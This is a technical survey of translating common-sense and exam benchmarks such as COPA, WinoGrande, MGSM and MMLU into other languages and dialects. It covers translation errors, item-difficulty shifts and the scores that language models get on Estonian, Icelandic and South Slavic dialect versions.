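Some items depend on wordplay or figures of speech that don't carry over into the other language, so the translator has to replace them. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) adapts two tests of implied meaning into Slovene. In one English item, a mother calls her son's girlfriend "100% polyester", meaning that her behaviour isn't natural. In the Slovene version, the girlfriend is "playing blind mice", and the right answer is that she isn't being quite honest. Another English item is a joke about a dead French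 mime, with the punchline "He went quietly". In the Slovene version, a circus sacks two clowns, who leave "without a circus", an idiom for "without a fuss". The Slovene items are good, but they share only the type of question with the English ones.

### When tense is optional

COPA's sentences are all in the past tense, and English verb forms distinguish the background ("I was expecting company") from the event ("I tidied up my house"). Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Mandarin have no grammatical tense. Mandarin can mark a completed event with the particle *le*, but speakers often omit it, and XCOPA's translators did too wherever that sounded more natural. The Mandarin for "I wanted to conserve energy" (*wǒ xiǎng jiéyuē néngyuán*) can therefore also mean "I want to conserve energy". Adding markers everywhere would keep the information in the English but make the Mandarin stilted.

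Losing tense in translation probably does little damage. English COPA doesn't mark which event came first either, since it never uses forms like "had sobbed". The reader learns the order from the question, which asks for a cause or a result, and translation preserves that question. Ponti and colleagues' scores show no obvious penalty. XLM-R Large, after training on English questions about social situations, averaged 75.8% on the four languages without tense and 71.5% on Estonian, Italian and Turkish, which mark it. The amount of training text in each language could account for that difference, but a serious loss of information about time should have lowered the scores for the languages without tense.

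### Faults already in the English

Translators read items more closely than most users do, and they find mistakes. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports changes to 22 English questions, 8.8% of a translated set of school maths problems, to make them clearer or less ambiguous. One asked for a length of time without specifying minutes. Most of the ambiguous questions were found because their translations kept failing later checks. For one of their tests, Brglez and Vintar used an English source that was itself translated from Korean. Parts of it were so unclear that they machine-translated the other language versions to work out what the items meant.

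Translation can change a fault in the English item. An English sentence can have two readings, but the target language may force the translator to choose one, as with the German shovel and rake. If that choice contradicts the label, an ambiguous item becomes a mislabeled one.

### The Estonian WinoGrande study

*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* shows how often these faults occur across a whole test. A master's student in translation studies translated all 1,767 test items and revised them with a professional translator. They gave every character an Estonian name. Where two English items formed a pair, they kept at least 70% of the words the same and used identical options, including case endings. This is hard because Estonian has 14 cases. They localised 53 items (3%) and corrected 89 (5%) that were ambiguous or had the wrong label in English.

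Two other members of the team then answered all the Estonian items, with the option of marking an item "undecidable". They matched the intended answers 95% and 92% of the time, close to the 94% that people scored on the English test, and Cohen's kappa between them was 0.816. One marked 22 items undecidable and the other marked 106, with eight in common. Random marking would have produced an overlap of one or two, so a few items are probably still ambiguous, but most of the marks seem to reflect how strict each person was.

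For comparison, the team had OpenAI models translate the same items twice. GPT-4o got a short prompt that only asked for a translation. It often gave the options in their dictionary form, which didn't fit the gap, and it used two different words for jello in a pair of items about spilled jello. GPT-4.1 then got detailed prompts with solved examples, warnings about number and case, and a list of Estonian names in all 14 cases. The second translation fixed the jello pair, but because the model and the prompt both changed, it isn't clear which change fixed it.

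Twelve models answered all four versions, with three solved items in the prompt.

| Model | English | Human translation | Change from English (points) | GPT-4o, short prompt | GPT-4.1, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 93.7% | −1.0 | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6% | 91.1% | +1.5 | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 88.6% | +0.8 | 82.2% | 81.8% |
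| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 82.9% | −0.6 | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4% | 82.6% | −2.8 | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.3% | 78.4% | −5.9 | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.9% | 74.8% | −5.1 | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.6% | 74.6% | +1.0 | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% | 71.4% | −12.0 | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 59.6% | 61.3% | +1.7 | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 54.2% | −1.3 | 53.8% | 53.1% |
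| Apertus 8B | 51.9% | 51.5% | −0.4 | 51.2% | 51.2% |

Every model did better on the human translation than on either machine translation, the nine larger ones by 5 to 9 points. The three smallest scored too close to chance for the translation to matter much. The detailed prompts barely changed the scores.

The translator who had made the human version also compared the machine translations with the English, looking only at meaning. She excluded the localised items, the corrected items and the eight that both annotators had found undecidable, leaving 1,617. Of these, 246 (15.2%) had lost or changed their meaning with the short prompt and 191 (11.8%) with the detailed ones. In one item, somebody was sorry because Christine's cat was bitten by Jessica's dog. In the Estonian, the cat bites the dog, so Christine is now the one with a reason to apologise. The Estonian phrase for "was sorry" can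 also mean "was upset", which might describe either woman.

These changed meanings account for only part of the drop in scores. On the 1,617 items, the four larger open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B and the two big Llamas) averaged 4.0 points lower on the detailed-prompt translation than on the human one. They lost 9.1 points on the 191 items with a changed meaning and 3.3 on the other 1,426, but the second group is so much larger that it contributes about 2.9 of the 4.0 points. The translator hadn't counted bad grammar or unnatural wording as faults, and these may have made the items in the second group harder. Any help the models got from accidental clues, such as the singular verb in the beans item, was too small to offset the loss.

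### What a repair costs

Correcting or localising an item improves the Estonian version, but the item then no longer matches the English original. The average scores of those four open-weight models show how much this mismatch matters.

| Items | Number | English | Human translation | GPT-4.1, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | 53 | 88.2% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Corrected | 89 | 56.5% | 73.0% | 44.9% |
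| Comparable | 1,617 | 81.3% | 74.7% | 70.7% |

The models score close to chance on the 89 faulty items in English, as expected if many have no right answer or the wrong label. After correction, the same models do almost as well on them as on other Estonian items. The machine translation kept the faults, and the score fell to 44.9%. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* suggests that translation may have amplified the errors. But with only 89 items, the standard error at chance level is about 5 points, so the score could easily be the result of guessing.

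There is no sign that using local names and plants made the Estonian items easier. Models score 6 points higher on the localised items than on the comparable ones, but the localised items were already about 7 points easier in English. From English to Estonian, scores fall by 7.5 points on the localised items and 6.6 on the comparable ones.

The corrections distort the comparison between languages. The four models score 6.6 points higher in English than in Estonian on the comparable items, but only 5.5 points higher on the whole test, mainly because the 89 corrected items favour Estonian. The five closed models average 0.4 points higher in English on the whole test. The same effect may make their gap look slightly smaller than it is, but the study doesn't give their scores on the comparable items separately.

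One solution is to correct the English items too, as *Mind the Gap... or Not?* did with its maths questions. The two versions then match again, but the new English scores can't be compared with years of published results on the old version. The Estonian team instead planned to release labels marking the faulty English items. Anyone comparing the two languages could then leave those items out, and all 1,767 could still be used to test a model in Estonian.

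## How much do translation errors change scores and item difficulty?

On the Estonian WinoGrande, four open-weight models lost about 9 points on the items whose meaning the machine translation had changed. This result covers only one test in one language, and a single translator decided which items had changed. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann and three colleagues estimate the drop in scores from translation errors across several tests and languages, and try to separate it from the effects of other causes of difficulty in translated items.

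### Finding the errors

They use EU20, the set of five English tests translated with DeepL. MMLU contains exam questions, ARC contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems with numerical answers. TruthfulQA covers things that people often get wrong. In HellaSwag, the only common-sense test of the five, the task is to identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

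Nine professional translators and linguists, one per language, checked 25 items each. They highlighted every faulty stretch of text (an *error span*), labelled the type of error and rated it major or minor. Accuracy errors change the meaning, as when the French version of a medical question describes a 14-year-old boy with breast growth as a female patient. Fluency errors affect only the grammar or style. The experts marked about six spans per item, partly because these items are much longer than COPA's.

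Checking thousands of items this way would be expensive, so Thellmann and colleagues gave the same task to four language models and to xCOMET-XXL, a version of COMET that marks errors without a correct translation to compare against. A program's span matched an expert's if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter span. The F1 score combines the share of the experts' spans that a program found with the share of the program's spans that the experts had also marked. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.55, and none of the others scored above 0.28.

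### The cost in points

The next step was to relate these errors to right and wrong answers. Eight open-weight models, with roughly 6 to 111 billion parameters, gave 4,993 answers to 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. Thellmann and colleagues left out HellaSwag because its wrong endings are odd on purpose, which makes real faults in the English hard to identify. They fitted the formula

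P(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. T is 1 if the translation contains at least one error, S is 1 if the English original has a fault, and E is 1 if the same model answered the English item correctly. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model.

E accounts for the fact that some items are hard in any language. Many models get long, convoluted exam questions wrong even in English, and such questions are also easier to mistranslate. A plain comparison of items with and without translation errors would therefore attribute to the translation difficulty that was already in the question.

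S covers errors carried over from the English source. One ARC question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German version translates this literally as *terrestrische Pflanzen*. Models may well fail this item in German, and a checker may wrongly mark the phrase as a mistranslation.

With both controls in place, items with at least one translation error had success rates 5.6 to 7.5 points lower, depending on which language model had marked the errors. In a second analysis, which kept only the items that a model had solved in English, success rates were 6.1 to 10.7 points lower.

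| Who marked the errors | F1 against experts | Spans per item | Loss, all items (points) | Loss, items solved in English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.28 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Large | 0.23 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama 4 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 10.7 |

The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero except for xCOMET on all items, where the interval just touches zero. Faults in the English lower scores by about 3.5 to 3.8 points in the first analysis, but those intervals include zero. Leaving S out of the formula changes the estimated effect of translation errors by at most about half a point, so this control mattered little here.

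Oddly, programs with such different F1 scores give such similar estimates of the loss. On the 225 expert-checked items, the five programs agreed barely more than chance on whether an item contained any error, though nearly all of these items did, which makes agreement beyond chance hard to achieve. If each program's marks are a noisy version of the truth, the noise lowers the estimate and the real loss is larger. The marks might also correlate with something else that lowers models' scores, such as item length. E removes only part of that effect, and the analysis is correlational, so it can't rule this out.

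T also counts an item with one clumsy phrase the same as an item in which the translation changed the patient's sex, so the 7-point loss is an average over errors that have no effect and errors that ruin the item. The larger loss in Estonian, where the translator flagged only changes of meaning, is consistent with this.

In the first analysis, 63% of the answers were to questions in which GPT-5.2 had found a translation error. Multiplying this share by the loss of 6.8 points gives an estimated drop of 4.3 points in the average score. The eight models got 73.0% right in English and 58.9% in translation, so translation errors would explain a little under a third of the 14.1-point gap. The rest would be due to the models' weaker command of the other languages and to errors that GPT-5.2 missed.

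### Scores fall, but the order of models hardly changes

Thellmann and colleagues also used their formula to predict what each model would score if the translations had no errors. The scores rose by 1 to 4.6 points, and the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. This is weak evidence that translation errors don't affect the ranking, because the formula has a single β₁ for all models, so removing the errors was bound to raise all the scores by similar amounts.

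Direct comparisons of human and machine translations are more convincing. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, has both. Every model scored lower on average with the machine translations, but the model rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.97. Only three pairs of adjacent models swapped places, and their scores had not differed significantly to begin with. On the Estonian WinoGrande, all twelve models rank in the same order on GPT-4o's translation as on the human one, though they lose up to 7 points. Models can therefore rank much the same on a bad translation as on a good translation of the same items, though their ranking on a native test could be different.

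### An audit of Icelandic tests

The number of faulty items in a translated test depends heavily on who or what translated it. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked samples from most of the tests on two public leaderboards for Icelandic, one run by the company Miðeind and the other by the EuroEval project. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, rated each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. "Flawed" covers mistakes in spelling, grammar or vocabulary, and "severely flawed" covers wrong answers and very poor machine translation.

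The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance.

| Icelandic test | Translation | Items checked | Result | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine | 250 | No valid items, almost all severely flawed | 0.22 |
| MMLU | Machine | 28 | Under 10% valid | 0.31 |
| ARC (EuroEval) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed | 0.39 |
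| ARC (Miðeind) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with names localised | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed | 0.61 |
| WinoGrande | Human, localised | 109 | None severely flawed | 0.54 |

The two common-sense tests are at opposite ends of the quality range. Raters found no severe flaws in 109 WinoGrande items, so the true rate of severe flaws is probably below 3%. No rater accepted any HellaSwag item, and the low alpha reflects only disagreement over whether items were flawed or severely flawed. Some of the strangeness may come from the English original, where the wrong endings are also strange, but that can hardly explain why all 250 items were bad. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend discarding the test.

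The same model translated both ARC versions, so users can learn little about a translation's quality from the model's name. Each version also has faults that any reader would have caught. One question in EuroEval's data is just the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Miðeind's version replaces people's surnames with Icelandic ones, so it credits Louis Guðmundsson instead of Louis Pasteur with a process for reducing bacteria in milk.

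Claims of human translation aren't always reliable either. Belebele's developers say they used no machine translation for the test, which covers reading in 122 language varieties. In one Icelandic item, the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the option given is *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues conclude that the translators probably used machine translation at least some of the time.

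The raters usually knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter with those tests. They also didn't measure how translation errors affected scores. A model can often work out what a badly translated question means, so a test could still produce sensible scores even if only 20% of its items were valid.

### Counting the numbers

Few projects can pay for such an audit, but *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* includes a cheap automatic check that compares numbers across translations. Nobody has to read the languages or mark anything to use it.

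The check found several real faults in a multilingual set of school maths problems. In one problem, eight apartments are vacant in each of five complexes, but the Chinese version says every apartment is vacant, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. Two Thai items had lost the phrase "than the other N combined", so their comparisons were incomplete. The check also raised false alarms because Bengali has its own digits and Japanese has a different way of writing fractions.

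This check can't catch a translation error that leaves the numbers unchanged. For example, one problem asks what percentage of the puppies have spots. The English version says that each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese versions omit "with spots". The reference answer is 89% (801 of 900 puppies), but the Bengali text mentions only 99 spotted puppies, which gives 11%. All twelve models scored 0% on both versions of this problem in both languages. The error was found only because human reviewers and an automatic grader disagreed about why the models had failed. Two further checks, on sentence lengths and repeated words, were as likely to flag good translations as faulty ones.

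The number check is nearly useless for COPA because the test's sentences, which are about things like ladders, hamburgers and gavels, rarely contain a number that a translation could omit.

Questions that most strong models fail can reveal translation errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* used this method on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. In one problem, every second glass is cheaper in the English version, but every additional glass is cheaper in the German. The method misses errors that models can work around by guessing. Most models solved a problem in which Tuesday had become Thursday, and the researchers noticed that error only by reading the problem.

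Correcting the questions and the marking program reduced GPT-5's gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. The model had originally scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. About 10 points of the gap came from the marking program, which misread French numbers such as 2.000 for two thousand. Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points in French. The procedure made a smaller gap more likely, and partly guaranteed it, because the team reworked failed questions until models could solve them. This could have eliminated questions that were correctly translated but harder in French, along with the mistranslated ones.

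### Does a correct translation keep its difficulty?

Even a translation without errors may be harder than the original if it uses a rarer word or a longer sentence, or depends on an idea less familiar to its readers. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, can measure this difference in difficulty. It estimates each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

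In the one-parameter model, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly is

P = σ(θ − b).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A language model with θ = 1 has a chance of σ(1), or 73%, on an item with b = 0. If translation raises b to 1, the chance drops to σ(0), or 50%. The same change lowers a stronger model's chance by less. With θ = 3, the chance falls from 95% to 88%, a loss of 7 points instead of 23. Researchers therefore measure changes in difficulty in logits, the units of b, rather than in percentage points.

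Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in English and −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 in Swahili. All three are at least 0.5 harder in Swahili. This shared shift of 0.5 might mean the models know Swahili less well, or that Swahili makes every item a bit harder. We can't tell which from the scores, because adding the same number to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves θ − b unchanged.

The third item is harder by another 1.0 on top of the shared shift. This is *differential item functioning* (DIF), which means that an item is harder or easier in one language than the overall difference between the languages would predict. With θ = 1, the chance of a correct answer on this item falls from 50% to 18%, while the shared shift alone would have lowered it only to 38%. A shared shift lowers a language's average score, whereas DIF changes how difficult the items are relative to each other,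 so a model's particular strengths and weaknesses may look different in translation for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Two tests and about 100 models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied these models to MGSM in eleven languages and to Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven. They tested 102 language models on MGSM and 103 on Global MMLU, all open-weight and with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

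They also fitted two formulas with more parameters. The two-parameter model, P = σ(a(θ − b)), gives each item a discrimination a, which is high if the item separates strong models sharply from weak ones. The three-parameter model, P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), adds c, the chance that a very weak model gets the item right.

If translation doesn't change the items' properties, these numbers should rank the items similarly in every language. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, and equals 1 when they are identical. With m languages, the average correlation between two languages' rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so unrelated rankings give a W of about 1/m rather than 0.

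| Item property | W, MGSM | Average correlation, MGSM | W, Global MMLU (range over six subject areas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Discrimination (two-parameter model) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13–0.32 |
| Unrelated rankings | 0.09 | 0 | 0.14 |

Item difficulty is moderately consistent across languages. A correlation of 0.50 means that items that are hard in one language tend to be hard in another, with many exceptions. The correlation is highest between German and Russian, at 0.72, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination is barely consistent across languages, and in at least one subject area of Global MMLU, the rankings agree no more than unrelated rankings would. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and estimated discrimination separately within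 one language, the halves had an average correlation of 0.61, so noisy estimates aren't the main reason for the disagreement between languages.

This matters to anyone who shortens a test by keeping only its most informative items. Dhar and colleagues chose half the Global MMLU items in one language and compared the ranking of language models on that half with the full ranking in another language. The correlation was 0.88 when they chose items with the one-parameter model and 0.73 when they used the three-parameter model, which relies on discrimination. A random half gives about 0.70.

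To test for DIF, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors to estimate the shared shift. They then tested whether the difficulty of each remaining item had changed relative to English. On MGSM, 48.3% had changed significantly, ranging from 34% to 63% across the ten languages. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, with Swahili at 69% and the other five languages between 21% and 27%. For a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, the difference in difficulty changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points on average across all tested items, and by about 38 across the items with significant changes.

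These percentages exclude the anchors, which were chosen as the most stable items. If no anchor has DIF, the share of all items with DIF is still about 36% on MGSM and 24% on Global MMLU.

Dhar and colleagues' results don't settle which subjects translate best. They suggest that science items survive translation better, because their difficulty orders agree more closely (a W of 0.65, against 0.56 for the other subjects). However, science, technology, engineering and maths also had the highest share of items with DIF, at 45%, while the humanities had the lowest, at 24%. The humanities share may be low because those items were so easy for these models that few changes could reach significance.

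DIF also doesn't show why an item is harder in one language than in another. Dhar and colleagues used the original MGSM, in which the Google team had found mistranslations. A German item with the wrong price rule will look harder in German, and a marking program that misreads French numbers would make items with large answers look harder in French. So some of the 48% probably comes from errors like these rather than from differences in difficulty between correct translations. Repeating the analysis on the corrected questions would help to separate the two.

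### From exam questions to common sense

The loss of 6 to 8 points was found on exam, science and maths questions. The number check used maths problems, and the DIF results come from maths and exam questions. None of these studies covered COPA, PIQA or WinoGrande. The direct evidence on common-sense items comes from the Estonian comparison, which measured scores, and the Icelandic audit, which counted faults.

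The direction of the effect should carry over, since a model can't reliably answer a question that has lost the information it depends on, but the size probably won't. COPA items are only three short sentences, so they offer fewer places for an error, but each error is more likely to affect the causal link. The number of options also matters, because accuracy on unanswerable items falls to chance level, not to zero. If errors make 10% of items unanswerable and a model would otherwise get 95% right, its score falls by 9.5 points on a maths test with open answers, 7 on a test with four options and only 4.5 on COPA. But if the errors swap which alternative is right, as with the cat and the dog in the Estonian item, the same model loses 9 points on COPA.

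Guessing makes changes in difficulty harder to detect in the same way. With c = 0.5 and a = 1, moving b from 0 to 1 lowers the chance that a model with θ = 1 answers correctly from 87% to 75%, about half the drop in the earlier example. A DIF study of COPA would therefore need more models than a study of maths problems to detect the same change.

Some evidence suggests that wording alone affects the difficulty of common-sense items. *WinoWhat* rewrote WinoGrande's English validation sentences so that the blank comes at the end. Language models drafted the new sentences, and people chose the best drafts and corrected many of them. All ten models, from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families, scored 6 to 12 points lower on the new version, although both versions were in English. Part of the drop may have other causes. The scoring changed from the probability of the words after the blank to the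 probability of the option itself, and in a sample of 100 rewritten sentences, all three annotators accepted only 85. Still, if rewording within English can lower scores by close to this much, a drop of a few points on a correct translation is not enough to show that a model reasons worse in the other language.

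## How was COPA carried into three South Slavic dialects, and what do models score there?

DIALECT-COPA (Ljubešić et al., 2024) provides versions of COPA in three dialects: Cerkno in Slovenia, Chakavian in Croatia and Torlak in Serbia. Dialect versions are a good way to measure how much, if at all, new wording alone lowers scores. People in the Slovenian town of Idrija are about as familiar with ladders, hamburgers and parking meters as people in Ljubljana, so the content of an item should be about equally familiar in the local dialect and in the standard language. A gap between the two scores therefore comes mainly from the language.

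### Three dialects and three translators

The dialects had to differ clearly from the standard language and from each other, and each needed a reliable translator. The choice often depended on that last condition. For Slovenian, DIALECT-COPA uses the Cerkno dialect because that was what the available translator spoke. The Prekmurje dialect, or those of the Slovenian minorities in Italy, Austria and Hungary, would also have been suitable. For Croatian, it uses Chakavian as spoken in Žminj, near the northern Adriatic, because Shtokavian is very close to standard Croatian and Kajkavian is rather close to standard Slovenian. The third dialect, Torlak, has ties to Serbian, Macedonian and Bulgarian, and UNESCO lists it as vulnerable. The version in DIALECT-COPA is from the area around Lebane, where the speech is closer to standard Serbian than the most typical Balkan varieties are.

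One native speaker per dialect translated all 1,000 items, following XCOPA's guidelines. Unlike XCOPA's translators, they worked from both the English original and the translation into the nearest standard language. Ljubešić and colleagues wanted differences between the dialect and standard versions to come from the varieties themselves, not from translators reading the English differently. But a translator who can see the standard text may keep its words where dialect speakers would use others, which would make the dialect version easier for a model that knows the standard language.

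Translating COPA took less work than writing new items and was safer, since COPA was already a proven test. It also lets researchers compare varieties item by item. The same sentences can test machine translation between dialect and standard language, and recordings of them could test speech understanding.

Anyone can download the 400 training and 100 validation items. The project shares the 500 test items only on request, to keep them out of the training data of future models. This protects only the dialect wording, because the English originals and their labels have been public for years. A model trained on them may still match a dialect item to its English original and give the memorised answer.

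### Writing down a spoken variety

None of the three dialects has an official spelling. The translators' main instruction was to write as they would to another speaker of the dialect, so each version follows one person's habits.

Word order caused more trouble. Sentences in written standard Slavic languages tend to move from known information to new, with the emphasis at the end. Dialect writing stays closer to speech and orders words more freely. The translators tried to follow this freer order but sometimes found it hard, because many COPA sentences already seemed artificial to them and sounded even more so in dialect.

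In one training item, for example, the premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the reader chooses whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. Few people would say the premise aloud in any variety, and it is even less likely in a dialect that people mostly speak with family and neighbours. The translated items therefore test whether a model can read bookish sentences in dialect spelling, which may be easier or harder than following what speakers write to each other.

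The translators also had to choose genders, which Slavic grammar often marks, and in Slovenian they had to decide when to use the separate form for exactly two people. Where the English didn't indicate gender or number, they distributed the options evenly.

### GPT-4 and Mixtral in 2024

Ljubešić and colleagues tested one closed model, the January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and one open-weight model, Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B. They used the 400 training items as test items so that others could repeat the experiment with public data. Neither model trained on them. The researchers wrote the instructions in English, told the model that the task was in another language without naming it, and asked for "1" or "2" as the answer. In the ten-shot runs, they also included the first ten validation items with their answers in the prompt.

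| Language variety | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, ten-shot | Mixtral, zero-shot | Mixtral, ten-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.8% | 99.5% | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| Slovenian | 96.0% | 98.0% | 68.3% | 80.3% |
| Cerkno | 59.5% | 73.8% | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| Croatian | 96.3% | 98.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |
| Chakavian | 77.8% | 87.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Serbian | 96.8% | 99.0% | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| Torlak | 92.5% | 96.8% | 63.8% | 74.8% |
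| Macedonian | 94.5% | 97.8% | 66.5% | 70.3% |

GPT-4 was almost as good in the four standard languages as in English. In Cerkno, its accuracy was 36.5 points lower than in Slovenian, a difference of 146 of the 400 items. Its chance-corrected score fell from 0.92 to 0.19, so without examples GPT-4 did about as well in Cerkno as if it had answered a fifth of the items correctly and guessed the rest. Faulty labels or culturally strange items can't explain this, because GPT-4 answered nearly all the same items correctly in Slovenian. Either it could not read the dialect or the Cerkno translation is faulty, and no second speaker has checked the translation.

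Ten examples raised GPT-4's accuracy by 14.3 points in Cerkno, 9.2 in Chakavian and 4.3 in Torlak. Ljubešić and colleagues point out that accuracy rose most in the hardest dialects. But GPT-4 had only 7.5 points left to gain in Torlak, and the share of its errors that disappeared was largest there, at 57%, compared with 41% in Chakavian and 35% in Cerkno.

### Do scores follow distance from the standard language?

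The project used the Levenshtein ratio to measure how far each dialect version is from its standard counterpart. The ratio counts the letter or word changes needed to turn one sentence into the other and converts the count into a similarity between 0 and 1, where 1 means identical. For example, "She poured milk in the bowl" is *Nalila je mlijeko u zdjelicu* in Croatian and *Nalila je mlieko va škudelico* in Chakavian. Two of the five words are the same, so the word similarity is 0.4. *Mlijeko* and *mlieko* count as different words, but they differ by only one letter, which barely lowers the character similarity.

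The third measure takes the 100 most common words in each version, which are mostly small grammatical words, and counts how many the two versions share.

| Dialect and standard language | Character similarity | Word similarity | Shared among the 100 commonest words | GPT-4's zero-shot loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torlak and Serbian | 0.698 | 0.376 | 39 | 4.3 |
| Chakavian and Croatian | 0.613 | 0.297 | 28 | 18.5 |
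| Cerkno and Slovenian | 0.647 | 0.293 | 24 | 36.5 |

Ljubešić and colleagues write that the losses roughly follow character and word similarity. This holds for Torlak, which is the closest to its standard language on every measure and had the smallest loss. But by character similarity, Chakavian is further from Croatian than Cerkno is from Slovenian, yet GPT-4 did far better in Chakavian. Word similarity puts these two dialects in the right order, but only by 0.004, which is no real difference. The overlap of common words is the only measure that clearly puts them in the right order, and with just two dialects to order, any measure has an even chance of doing so by luck.

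None of the measures explains why GPT-4 lost twice as many points in Cerkno as in Chakavian, but the grass item suggests one reason. "The grass was cut" is *Trava je bila pokošena* in standard Croatian, standard Slovenian and the Chakavian version, but *Traua je bla pakuošena* in the Cerkno version. Elsewhere in the item, the Chakavian translator uses local words such as *hlat* for "shadow". If this item is typical, Chakavian replaces some words completely and leaves others unchanged, whereas Cerkno slightly respells nearly all of them. Small respellings keep character similarity high because they change few letters, but they leave a model with few words it has seen before. That would also fit the low overlap of common words in Cerkno.

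Another possible reason is the amount of dialect text online. Nobody has published a count for these dialects, but among the four standard languages, the amount of text seems to matter little for GPT-4. Slovenian has by far the most resources and Macedonian the fewest, but their zero-shot scores differ by only 1.5 points.

The distances also depend on the translators. If the Torlak translator relied more on the Serbian text than the others did on theirs, both the similarity and the score would rise, even if Torlak itself were no easier for models. Ljubešić and colleagues suggest that the Torlak translator's own speech is closer to standard Serbian.

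### How can a model do worse than guessing?

Mixtral's 40.5% in Cerkno is oddly low. Guessing on 400 items would give 50% on average, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the score is 3.8 standard errors below chance.

More cases came from a contest on DIALECT-COPA at VarDial 2024, a workshop on language technology for dialects and closely related languages. *JSI and WüNLP at the DIALECT-COPA Shared Task* (Ljubešić, Kuzman and colleagues, 2024) describes the joint work of two teams, one from the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI) in Ljubljana and one mainly from the University of Würzburg (WüNLP). The teams gave ten models the same zero-shot prompt.

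| Model | Slovenian | Cerkno | Serbian | Torlak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.0% | 59.5% | 96.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.2% | 54.7% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| mT0-XXL | 78.7% | 54.0% | 76.5% | 71.3% |
| Aya 101 | 72.8% | 53.0% | 66.5% | 62.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.3% | 40.5% | 71.3% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 59.3% | 52.2% | 61.8% | 55.2% |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 51.5% | 28.5% | 53.7% | 48.7% |
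| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 50.7% | 48.7% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 50.0% | 48.5% | 45.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.5% | 2.0% | 14.5% | 9.0% |

Llama 2 got eight of the 400 Cerkno items right. The teams explain that Llama 2 and Falcon often gave answers that chose neither alternative, and such answers count as wrong. The same fault would account for Mixtral's score. If a share u of the answers is unreadable and the rest are guesses, accuracy is

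(1 − u)/2.

An accuracy of 40.5% then corresponds to u = 19%, or 76 of the 400 answers. For the newer Mistral 7B model, which scored 28.5%, u would be 43%. Both models rose to about 50% in Cerkno when the prompt included ten solved items, each followed by "1" or "2", as one would expect if the examples mainly taught them how to answer.

Answer bias is a less likely cause in its simplest form. A model that always picks the first alternative still gets about half the items right, because the two labels are about equally common. To fall well below 50%, a model has to be drawn to the wrong alternatives. COPA's wrong alternatives could have this effect, because they were written to have some link to the premise. In the grass item, only the wrong alternative repeats the word for grass, so a model that recognised only *traua* would choose the cut grass. Mixtral's raw answers would show which explanation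 is right, but the published scores don't.

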